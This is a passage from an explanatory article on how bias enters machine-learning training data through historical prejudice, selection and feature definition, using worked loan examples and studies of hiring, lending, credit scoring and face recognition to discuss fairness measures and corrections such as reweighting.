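# Bias in training data from historical prejudice, selection and feature definition, and its correction by reweighting and causal debiasing

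## How a model learns unfair behaviour from its data

Banks, hospitals and employers use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, extra medical care or a job interview. Such a model is a rule that a computer program works out from records of past cases. If those records reflect discrimination, leave people out or measure the wrong thing, the rule tends to treat some groups worse than others, even if nobody intended it. Researchers call such flaws in the records bias in the training data.

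Researchers commonly propose two kinds of correction, reweighting and causal debiasing. Reweighting changes how much each past case counts when the program works out its rule, without changing the cases themselves. A case with a weight of 2 counts as much as two identical cases. Causal debiasing starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which facts about a person, including group membership, influence which others. It then removes from the data or the predictions the effects of group membership that people have judged unfair. Other researchers prefer to collect better data or change how a prediction turns into a decision. Which approach makes sense depends a good deal on how the bias got into the records.

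### Fitting a rule to past cases

The models at issue are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes recorded facts about a person (the features) and predicts an unknown outcome, such as whether the person will repay a loan. To build one, a developer gathers cases in which the outcome (the label) is already recorded. The program typically starts with an arbitrary rule, compares its predictions with the labels, adjusts the numbers in the rule to reduce the average error slightly, and repeats this until the error stops falling. The calculation does not take into account why a label has the value it has.

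*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the best rule that this procedure could reach. The rule guesses positive for a combination of features if more than half of the people with that combination have a positive label, and negative otherwise. The cut-off of one half is best only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would set it higher.

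In an invented example, a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, 600 from an advantaged Group A and 400 from a disadvantaged Group B. Each record labels the applicant a good or bad risk.

| | Good risks | Bad risks | Total | Share of good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 360 | 240 | 600 | 60% |
| Group B | 120 | 280 | 400 | 30% |
| Both | 480 | 520 | 1,000 | 48% |

The share of a group that has the positive outcome is its base rate, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. Suppose the lender gives the program only each applicant's group. The base rate is above one half in Group A and below it in Group B, so the rule with the smallest error approves everyone in Group A and nobody in Group B. It agrees with 360 + 280 = 640 of the 1,000 labels, while rejecting everybody would agree with 520 and approving everybody with 480. Because the cut-off turns each group's share into a yes or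 no, a gap of 30 percentage points in the records becomes a gap of 100 points in the decisions. If the program also had income and debts as features, the rule would sort people within each group, but it would still use group wherever group helps to predict the label.

Deleting the group column may not remove the bias, because other features can reveal group membership. In this example, deletion leaves the program with no information about anyone, and since only 48% of all applicants are good risks, it rejects everybody. If postcodes are then added, in a city where the two groups live apart, the program learns the old rule again. Real data sets contain many such stand-ins. Weerts (2021), in *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness*, recounts how Amazon tried to train a model to screen résumés without using the applicant's gender, but the model penalised résumés that contained the word "women's",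 as in the name of a chess club. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives a general formula: if the labels carry a penalty that depends only on group, the model inherits more of that penalty the better its inputs reveal group membership. Deleting the column can therefore work when the other features reveal little. In one lending example with biased labels, in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), deletion was one of only two corrections that helped.

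### One table, several histories

The table can't show why Group B's base rate is half of Group A's, because several different causes could have produced exactly these counts. Loan officers may have marked down Group B applicants they would have passed if they had come from Group A. Decades of lower wages may have left Group B with little savings, so that its members really do default more often. The 400 may not be typical of the people in Group B who want loans. Or "good risk" may be defined by something, such as a long credit history, that indicates creditworthiness better in one group than in the other.

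Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proved that two different populations can be indistinguishable to any test that uses only group, outcome and score. They invented two populations of borrowers. In the first, repayment varies with group itself, and the most accurate score raises or lowers people according to their group. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the most accurate score is wealth. Most people would probably find the first score more objectionable, but group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both populations.

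More detailed records narrow down how prejudice could have changed the labels. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) use a toy data set of 100 candidates in which every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. They ask whether men and women could have had equal true base rates before prejudice changed some labels, assuming that a change depends only on a person's sex and true label. Changes to the men's labels would have left exceptions in those two categories, so the men's recorded rate of 5/7 must be their true rate. Two thirds of women with doctorates have positive labels, so prejudice turned at most a third of the women's true positives negative. The women's true rate is therefore at most 15/37, about 41%, and cannot equal the men's. When a hypothesis passes such a check, however, many different strengths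 of bias fit the data equally well, and choosing between them requires outside knowledge.

### Three measures of unfair treatment

Researchers measure unfairness by comparing rates between groups. Demographic parity requires the classifier to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the classifier must approve the same share of good risks in each group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so it must approve the same share of bad risks in each group as well. The calculation for the rule that approves Group A and rejects Group B is as follows.

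| Share approved | Group A | Group B | Measure that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants | 600 of 600 (100%) | 0 of 400 (0%) | Demographic parity |
| Of good risks | 360 of 360 (100%) | 0 of 120 (0%) | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| Of bad risks | 240 of 240 (100%) | 0 of 280 (0%) | Equalized odds |

This rule fails all three measures by the largest possible margin. A better classifier can satisfy some of them and fail others. For example, one that predicted every label correctly would approve 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B, so it would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds but miss demographic parity by 30 percentage points. According to *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), demographic parity is a stricter form of the "four-fifths rule" that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses. Under this rule, no group's selection rate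 may fall below 80% of the highest group's. The perfect classifier would fail that rule too, because Group B's selection rate would be only 50% of Group A's.

Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity, and they proposed the two measures based on error rates partly to avoid it. They also object that demographic parity does not depend on which applicants in each group are approved. A lender could satisfy it exactly by approving the 360 good risks in Group A and 240 of the bad risks in Group B.

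Their alternative assumes that the labels are correct. If the labels in Group B are wrong, a true positive rate computed from them describes the wrong set of people, and equalising it does not help any particular group. *Classification* accepts this criticism, adds that it applies to all supervised learning (fitting a model to labels), and suggests abandoning such a model if people cannot agree on an adequate label.

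### Accuracy on biased and unbiased test data

Bias in the data also affects measured accuracy. Developers test a classifier on cases they did not use to train it. In the loan example in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), a data set of 1,000 people is split into 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions and 300 for the final test. All of them come from the same records, so whatever distorts the training labels distorts the test labels too. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) describes accuracy as a measure of "label alignment", meaning how well predictions match the recorded labels. Unbiased test data would record the true outcomes for the population that the model will serve.

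Suppose that 120 of the 280 bad marks in Group B of the loan table went to people who would have repaid. Group B's true repayment rate is then 240 of 400, or 60%, the same as Group A's.

| Rule | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve Group A, reject Group B | 64% | 52% |
| Approve everyone | 48% | 60% |

A developer who has only the recorded labels would choose the rule that excludes Group B, and would think that approving everyone lowers accuracy by 16 points for the sake of fairness. But measured against the true outcomes, approving everyone is 8 points more accurate than excluding Group B.

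Many papers report a trade-off between fairness and accuracy in classifiers, which Favier and colleagues call false for this reason. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that ideal distributions always exist on which a classifier can be both optimally fair and optimally accurate. The proof does not show that the real population follows such a distribution.

Experiments give more direct support. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a data set of 856 school students with two sets of labels: people's guesses about how each student would do, and the actual results. They trained ten correction methods on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results, and the methods that had seemed to offer the best trade-off did worse on the actual results. The data set is small,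 and the actual results probably contain some bias as well, but few data sets have both kinds of label. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) reports the same reversal, though a much smaller one, on COMPAS, a set of records about US criminal defendants. A classifier trained under a fairness constraint was 1.8% more accurate than an ordinary one on unbiased test data and 0.8% less accurate on biased test data.

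Biased test data can also distort fairness measures. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". The experimenters deliberately corrupted the labels for a task that involved outlining regions in photographs of faces. As they raised the corruption level from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean labels.

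### Three sources of bias

Suresh and Guttag open with two stories. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses them more often in women than in men. She suspects that the records contain too few women who had heart attacks, adds more such cases, and the model improves. Her colleague trains a model to predict from résumés who would make a good lab technician, using human ratings of earlier candidates. It rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also collects many more examples of women, but the gap remains.

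Adding new cases filled the gap in the hospital records. More résumés did not fix the hiring data, because the ratings were faulty and each new résumé came with a rating from the same source. Suresh and Guttag describe this difference by separating how people are sampled from how they are measured, and collecting more data changes only the sampling.

Their framework has seven sources of harm, running from data collection to the use of the finished system. Three concern how the data come about, and these correspond roughly to the three sources of bias at the centre of this field's disputes. Historical prejudice is discrimination that reached the data through prejudiced recorded judgements or through real inequalities that past discrimination caused. Selection bias arises when inclusion in the data depends on group, outcome or both. Feature-definition bias arises from the choice of what to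 record as a feature or label, or from measuring it differently across groups. The usual case is a poor proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what one wants to know (the construct), such as health spending in place of health need.

The boundaries between these types of bias are partly a matter of convention. Suresh and Guttag class the hiring ratings as measurement bias, because a rating is a proxy for suitability. Here, prejudiced human judgements count as historical prejudice, because the data alone usually cannot distinguish them from real inequality. Weerts classifies them the same way, while granting that past hiring decisions are also a biased proxy. Feature-definition bias then covers faults in the quantity itself or in how it is measured, such as counting arrests to measure crime when police watch some neighbourhoods more closely. Many papers use "label bias" for systematic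 errors in labels from either source. Suresh and Guttag's "representation bias" is also somewhat wider than selection bias, because it includes groups so small that even a perfectly random sample contains too few of their members.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source of bias matters. They altered the training data in seven data sets in controlled ways and left the test data unchanged. On Adult, an income data set, the gap in true positive rates between men and women was initially 0.08. Removing 80% of the women from the training data raised it to 0.09, while changing 20% of the women's positive labels to negative raised it to 0.21. On a set of chest images, removing every woman raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06, while changing all of the women's positive labels raised it to 0.48. Wrong labels did the most harm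 when other features revealed group membership.

These results are compatible with the heart-attack story. Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random, regardless of outcome, and a model trained mostly on men can serve women well if the same signs matter in both. The results also support the hiring story. When 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out of the training data gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons than including it did. Only one of those six differences was larger than its standard deviation, so there is weak evidence that adding people with wrong labels does harm, but little sign that it helps.

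## Historical prejudice: records shaped by discrimination

### Two histories of the loan table

Two of the possible explanations for the loan table involve past discrimination. In one, prejudiced loan officers rated half of Group B's 240 good risks as bad, which fits the earlier comparison of recorded and true outcomes. In the other, the officers judged everyone correctly, but only 120 of the 400 could repay because earlier exclusion from jobs and housing had left the group with less wealth.

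| History | Group A: would repay | Group A: recorded as good risks | Group B: would repay | Group B: recorded as good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced labels | 360 of 600 | 360 | 240 of 400 | 120 |
| Unequal world | 360 of 600 | 360 | 120 of 400 | 120 |

A program would learn the same rule from either history, but changing 120 of Group B's bad marks to good would correct the records only if the officers were prejudiced, and the lender would still have to find out which 120 to change. If the world was unequal, the same change would create 120 false labels. A model that learned from them would approve people who go on to default, which costs the lender money and may leave the borrowers worse off.

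Someone might still want Group B to receive more loans, because its poverty is the result of an injustice. That is a moral choice about who should bear the cost of past exclusion, and repayment data can't settle it. (Both histories also assume that repayment is the right thing to predict, which is a separate question.)

### Prejudiced judgements

An early case of prejudiced labels comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes a program that a staff member, Dr Franglen, wrote to take over the first screening of applicants. Franglen studied how the selection panel made its choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. It gave women and people from ethnic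 minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or origin.

A person fitted this rule by hand, but the aim, as in machine learning, was to match the recorded judgements as closely as possible. By that standard the program succeeded. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it introduced no new bias and only reflected existing bias. This is probably mostly right, but a correlation of 90–95% still allows the program and the panel to disagree about individual applicants, so it can't establish that the program was no harsher than the panel.

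The problem extended beyond one school. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the United Kingdom's 28 medical schools in 1990. Ethnic minority applicants were less likely to get in, partly because they had weaker qualifications and applied later. Even with these and some other differences taken into account, they were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names. A model trained on these admissions would have learned patterns produced by both unequal qualifications and unequal treatment.

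Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is better known but harder to interpret. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using résumés from a ten-year period, most of them from men. The system penalised the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

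Dastin does not say what outcome the models learned to predict, and the explanation for the bias depends on it. If the label was a past hiring decision, a penalty on "women's" would suggest that recruiters had passed over candidates with that word on their résumés more often than similar candidates without it. If the models instead scored how closely a résumé resembled earlier ones, a shortage of women among those earlier résumés would be enough to explain the penalty. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were close to random, so it is weak evidence of how closely a working model reproduces prejudice.

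Neither case shows how common prejudiced judgements are. Experiments with invented applicants measure this better, because the experimenters control what differs between applicants. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the largest recent one, with 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Software assigned education, work history and other details at random, so the two sets of applicants did not differ systematically in anything else.

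Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, so the contact rate was about one-twelfth lower for Black names. The loan table assumes a much larger penalty of one-half. Names can also suggest social class, but Kline and colleagues found no clear sign that contact rates varied between first names of the same race and sex, so employers were probably responding mainly to race.

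Companies differed widely from the average. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the two groups fared equally well on average. An employer that trains a model on its own hiring records therefore can't use the national average to estimate how prejudiced its labels are. Estimates for particular companies are rare, though Kline and colleagues later graded 97 named employers in *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). Models can show such gaps too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found one of similar size in a 2023 language model, although 13 later models showed no gap or the reverse.

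The type of job also seems to matter. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) analysed 36,880 applications they had sent in 2016 and 2017 for fictitious new graduates. The callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for white men in management jobs, but only 1.7 points lower in office and administrative jobs. Braun and colleagues argue that discrimination is greater where employers rely on subjective judgement than where they can check applicants against firm criteria. To test this, they randomly gave some applicants extra credentials. In jobs with little room for judgement, an internship involving sales and client contact narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. Neither credential narrowed the gap in jobs that left more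 to judgement.

The jobs, unlike the credentials, were not randomized, so some other feature of management work could explain the contrast. But if Braun and colleagues are right, the labels that most need correcting come from the jobs with the least verifiable evidence for correcting them.

### Accurate records of an unequal world

Because these experiments give everyone equivalent qualifications, they can't show how much of a real gap comes from unequal circumstances. Mortgage data are more useful for this. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined nearly 9 million US applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders turned down 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The researchers then compared applicants who were alike in more and more respects.

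| What the compared applicants have in common | Black–white gap in denials (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 9 |
| The recommendation of automated underwriting software | 4.3 |
| That recommendation, plus credit score, debts, income, size of loan relative to the home's value, and other recorded facts | 2 |

Munnell and colleagues made a similar comparison with data from the early 1990s and found a remaining gap of about 8 points. Even the 2-point gap that Bhutta and colleagues found probably overstates unequal treatment by lenders, because they could not see everything that lenders saw, such as applicants' cash reserves. They also found that the gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders and larger at stricter ones, as one would expect if Black applicants were somewhat weaker on the unseen factors too.

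Other researchers have found more unequal treatment. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes evidence that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this work did not account for credit scores. The objection is serious because in their own data Black applicants' scores were on average about 40 points lower than white applicants'.

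Bhutta and colleagues define discrimination narrowly, as a lender treating people with the same risk factors differently because of race. They acknowledge that the risk factors may reflect earlier discrimination. For example, someone whom employers unfairly turned away may fall behind on bills and then have a poor credit score. Their results therefore suggest that lenders' own decisions now explain little of the gap, but don't show how much of it results from discrimination elsewhere.

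Credit scores show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Credit bureaus may not use race, income or address to calculate a score, yet in 2020 the average was 621 for Black people and 719 for white people. Black people were also more likely to fall behind on debts than white people with the same score. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people became delinquent on a debt in the next four years. If the scores exaggerated the risk of lending to Black people, Black people would have had the lower delinquency rate.

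Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth account for at most 10–35% of the differences in repayment, so the unequal-world history of the loan table, which explains the whole gap by wealth, is too simple for these data. They also studied families who moved and concluded that where people grew up explains at least half of the differences between hometowns. Their evidence that childhood surroundings also shape the racial gap is only suggestive.

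### Why deleting the group column fails

Several of these systems were never given data on race. The application form at St George's did not ask about it, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The mortgage software in Bhutta and colleagues' data is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but if lenders had always followed its recommendations, the gap in denial rates would still have been about 9 percentage points.

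Addresses can stand in for the deleted column even when the two groups are only partly segregated. Suppose the lender keeps only whether each applicant lives in the north or south of the city, and that 90% of Group A and 20% of Group B live in the north. Within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to have a good mark.

| | Group A | Group B | Recorded as good risks |
|---|---|---|---|
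| North | 540 | 80 | 348 of 620 (56%) |
| South | 60 | 320 | 132 of 380 (35%) |

With a cut-off of one half, the program approves applicants from the north and rejects those from the south, so it approves 90% of Group A and 20% of Group B. Deleting the column has reduced the gap in approvals from 100 points to 70. If the officers were prejudiced and actual repayment does not depend on address within each group, then 60% of applicants would repay in both halves of the city. Address would help the program only to predict whom the officers marked down. The rule would reject 192 of the 240 good risks in Group B, along with 36 good risks in Group A who live in the south.

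In an unequal world, deleting the group column can fail to close the approval gap even if no feature acts as a stand-in for group. Suppose the lender records savings, and everyone with savings repays and nobody else does. The program then approves the 360 people in Group A and the 120 in Group B who have savings, with or without the group column. Deleting savings too would close the gap, but the program would then have no way to tell who will repay.

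Many features both predict the outcome and reveal group membership, so it is hard to know which to delete. Dastin reports that Amazon's engineers made their models neutral to the offending terms but could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. The models already favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Deleting data on group membership also makes discrimination harder to detect. After St George's, the commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form, because nobody could compare acceptance rates between groups without knowing applicants' racial origin.

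### Whether an accurate model can be biased

People disagree about whether a model is biased if it predicts repayment as well as the available facts allow in a world that really is unequal. William Fair, a pioneer of credit scoring, thought it was not. A critical article in The Emancipator summarises his view as being that if a score widens racial inequality, the cause is objective risk, not subjective prejudice.

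The best argument for this position is that even a generous lender needs an accurate forecast to know what its generosity will cost and which borrowers are likely to need help. Changing the forecast makes the inequality harder to see and does not make anybody richer. Bhutta and colleagues make a similar argument about policy. They think tougher enforcement of fair-lending law can do little more to narrow the gap in denials, and that improving minority applicants' credit records may achieve more.

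Suresh and Guttag, by contrast, hold that historical bias can arise even with perfect measurement and sampling, if the world as it is leads to a model that does harm. The best argument for this view concerns the model's mistakes. Suppose a score sorts the applicants in the loan table into two bands, and in both groups 75% of the high band and 25% of the low band repay. Only one way of dividing each group between the bands fits the groups' overall repayment rates of 60% and 30%.

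| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 420 people, 315 good risks | 40 people, 30 good risks |
| Low band | 180 people, 45 good risks | 360 people, 90 good risks |

A given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in both groups. Yet the high band contains 87.5% of the people in Group A who would repay and only 25% of those in Group B. A lender that approves only the high band therefore turns away three quarters of the people in Group B who would repay.

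Bakker and colleagues distinguish calibration bias, where people with the same score go on to have different outcomes, from balance bias, where people with the same outcome had received different scores. They found both in US credit scores. By the calibration measure, the scores are too generous to Black borrowers relative to white ones, but scores also differ between people who later had the same repayment outcome.

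Critics can add that refusing credit to a poor group may help keep it poor, since people use loans to buy homes, study and start businesses. Bakker and colleagues put the racial gap in credit scores at 95 points at age 25 and 92 points at age 60. The gap's persistence alone does not show that refusals cause it, and their evidence suggests that childhood surroundings also contribute.

The two sides could agree on all of these numbers and still disagree about bias, because one uses the word to mean an error in the forecast and the other uses it to mean an injustice in the result. The argument from mistakes is harder for defenders of accuracy to dismiss, because it concerns people who would have repaid and doesn't require the lender to make up for anyone else's wrongs. However, it supports looking for features that identify the people in Group B who are likely to repay at least as strongly as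 it supports changing the labels.

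## Selection: people and outcomes missing from the data

Both accounts so far of how the loan table came about assume that the 400 Group B records cover everyone in Group B who applied. If some applicants are missing, the file can mislead even when every label in it is correct. The lender may have too few Group B records, creditworthy applicants may have dropped out more often than risky ones, or the lender may know loan outcomes only for the people it approved.

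### Too few examples

Because training reduces the average error over all cases, a group that supplies 5% of them has little influence on the rule the program learns. If different signs predict the outcome in that group, the program can get many of its members wrong while barely raising the average error. Small samples are also noisy. With only 20 Group B records, the recorded share of good risks could easily be off by 10 percentage points by chance.

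In an example from Suresh and Guttag, pregnant people make up only 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, so a medical model built from a random sample of that age range will probably work less well for them. The sampling is often uneven too. About 45% of the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a data set widely used to train image classifiers, came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. In 2017 Shankar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on ImageNet was significantly worse at recognising some subjects, such as a bridegroom, in photographs from Pakistan or India.

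The best-known case is commercial software that classifies gender from a photograph, which Buolamwini and Gebru audited in *Gender Shades* (2018). Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but only 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025). *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that a follow-up audit found the companies had updated their programs and substantially narrowed the gaps. Microsoft did so quickly by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. This quick improvement is what one would expect if undersampling was the main fault.

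Some gender classifiers are still much less accurate for some groups than for others. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on faces made by image generators. InsightFace and DeepFace correctly classified only 58.5% of the Black women in the newer generator's images, while FairFace scored at least 95.5% for women of every racial group. Artificial faces may exaggerate the problem, but FairFace's score suggests that these faces could be classified accurately.

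Face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person, has become much more accurate, but not equally accurate for everyone. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cited by the Federation of American Scientists, the rate of missed matches fell by two thirds between 2020 and 2025. False matches, where a program takes two people for one, remain very uneven across groups. As of March 2025, the ten best programs made on average about 23 times as many for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. This ratio may overstate the gap in practical use, since mislabelled photographs from some countries could inflate it. The chief scientist of one leading company, who has an obvious interest in a low figure, put the racial gap in practice at a factor of about 1.5.

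British police had a similar problem with the program they use to search custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory evaluated the program in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers searched for people who were not in the test database, so any match was false.

| | False matches, looser setting | Correct matches, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
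| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The false-match rate for Black women at the looser setting was 9.9%. The stricter setting produced no false matches for anyone, but the program missed more people who were in the database. The UK Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the government has bought a replacement, which can run at settings with no significant variation between groups.

It is uncertain how much of today's accuracy gap comes from under-representation in training data, partly because companies keep that data private. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation as a possible cause of uneven false matches, and attributes missed matches largely to poor photography, such as under-exposure of dark skin. The Federation of American Scientists found conflicting evidence. Western programs have done better on white faces and East Asian programs on East Asian faces, which suggests that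 training data contributes to the gap. But in some experiments balanced data did not produce equal accuracy, and in others less balanced data gave smaller gaps. Groups with equal numbers of images can also differ in other ways. In one data set with the same number of images from each of four racial categories, the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger. Collecting more photographs is therefore a reasonable first step, but it may not close the gap.

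### When the good risks go missing

In a third possible history of the loan table, Group B really had 700 applicants, and 420 of them would have repaid, which is 60%, the same as in Group A. Perhaps 300 of those 420 withdrew because a rival lender made them better offers, and the original lender deleted their applications.

| Group B | Good risks | Bad risks | Total | Share of good risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
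| All applicants | 420 | 280 | 700 | 60% |
| Missing from the file | 300 | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| In the file | 120 | 280 | 400 | 30% |

The file is the same as before, so the program again learns to approve Group A and reject Group B. All the labels in the file are now correct, and the rule matches 64% of them. But it is right for only 49% of all 1,300 applicants, while approving everyone would be right for 60%.

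More records from the same source would make the wrong figure look more certain. The next table shows the range that would contain the recorded share of good risks in about 95% of samples.

| Group B records | If every applicant is equally likely to be in the file | If good risks drop out as above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39–81% | 10–50% |
| 400 | 55–65% | 26–34% |
| 4,000 | 58–62% | 29–31% |

When low-risk applicants drop out, extra records bring the estimate closer to 30% instead of the true 60% it would approach with even sampling. To correct this, the lender would have to change how it collects records, for instance by keeping withdrawn applications and finding out whether those applicants repaid the rival.

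### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians call data missing at random if people who are alike in every recorded fact are equally likely to be missing whatever their outcome. Despite the name, some kinds of people can still be missing far more often than others. Suppose the rival advertises only in the north of the city, so more northerners withdraw. If the northerners in Group B who left were as likely to repay as those who stayed, the lender can use the records of those who stayed to represent those who left, for example by giving those records extra weight.

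Data are missing not at random if, among people with the same recorded features, the chance of being missing still depends on the outcome. This would happen if the rival read applicants' bank statements, which the lender never sees, and made offers only to people who were managing their money well. The northerners who stayed would then be worse risks than those who left, so giving more weight to those who stayed would not help. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, mention such a case, where borrowers take up an outside option whose availability is related to their creditworthiness.

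The lender cannot tell from its own records which situation it is in. Even if it had counted the 300 withdrawals, it would not know how many of those people were good risks.

| Good risks among the 300 missing | Group B's true share of good risks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 90 | 30% |
| 300 | 60% |

Only the second row is what we would expect if outcomes were missing at random given group, but all three rows leave the lender with the same 400 records. Adding more features would not show which row is correct, because the missing people could still differ in outcome from the recorded people who share those features. To choose between the rows, the lender needs outcomes for some of the missing people or knowledge of why they left.

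### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

Even a lender that keeps every application doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this problem selective labels. It is common where a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Courts learn whether defendants will miss their hearings only if they release them, and Kallus and Zhou add that child welfare agencies train models on the cases their caseworkers chose to pursue. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 data sets that researchers use to test fairness methods on realistic decisions, and found some form of selection bias in 85% of them.

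Because of selective labels, the lender finds out when it approves someone who defaults, but not when it rejects someone who would have repaid. If its policy is too harsh on Group B, the repayment records will contain no evidence of the mistaken rejections.

The missing outcomes are missing at random if the lender used only facts in the file, because two applicants with the same recorded facts then had the same chance of approval whether or not they would repay. Kallus and Zhou think this assumption is appropriate in many such cases, because the decision-maker cannot see the outcome in advance. It is less safe when officers interview applicants, because an officer may notice something that predicts repayment and act on it without writing it down.

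Even a complete record of applicants may leave out people who were discouraged from applying. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm that women know not to apply to. The firm can look fair if it treats its few female applicants well, even though its reputation has kept most women out of the data. They argue that developers should say which population a fairness measure is meant to describe, and that this should at least be the population on which the model will be used.

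### Fair in the records, unfair outside them

Requiring equal opportunity may not correct past unfairness when labels are selective, because the developer can check the approval rates of good risks only among people whom the lender approved in the past. Kallus and Zhou show that a model can pass this check and still be unfair across the whole population, a problem they call residual unfairness.

Suppose each group has 400 applicants who would repay, and an accurate credit score puts 100 of them in each of four bands. The lender used to approve everyone in Group A but only the top two bands in Group B. The developer now sets a cut-off for each group so that the new rule approves half of the people in that group's records who repaid.

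| Good risks | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 400 | 400 |
| With a recorded outcome | 400 | 200 |
| Approved by the new rule | 200 (top two bands) | 100 (top band) |
| Share approved, in the records | 50% | 50% |
| Share approved, all applicants | 50% | 25% |

Because the lender was strict with Group B in the past, the good risks it recorded in that group have higher scores than Group B's good risks in general. Any given cut-off therefore approves a larger share of the recorded good risks than of all good risks in Group B, so the developer sets the cut-off too high.

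Kallus and Zhou prove that this holds well beyond the example. If past selection raised the scores of Group B's recorded good risks but not Group A's, the adjusted model can never favour Group B and will harm it at some or all cut-offs. A sensible lender would favour high scores in both groups, so they also prove a weaker result, that the model still harms Group B over a range of cut-offs if the lender was sufficiently stricter with that group. In their simulated loan data, that range includes every cut-off that approves between 58% and 95% of the recorded good risks.

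The problem disappears if selection depends only on group, as it would if the lender had approved a random half of Group B. When the problem does occur, it can harm a different group from the one expected. In a set of credit card records, Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of customers with the lowest incomes, and the adjusted model was unfair to younger people over a range of cut-offs. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, it was unfair to older people.

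They also applied the argument to New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped about 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in around 90% of stops. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and adjusted it so that, among people who had been stopped, it would target 11% of the innocent people in every racial group. They then estimated what it would do across the whole city.

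| Innocent people wrongly targeted | In the stop records | In the city (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
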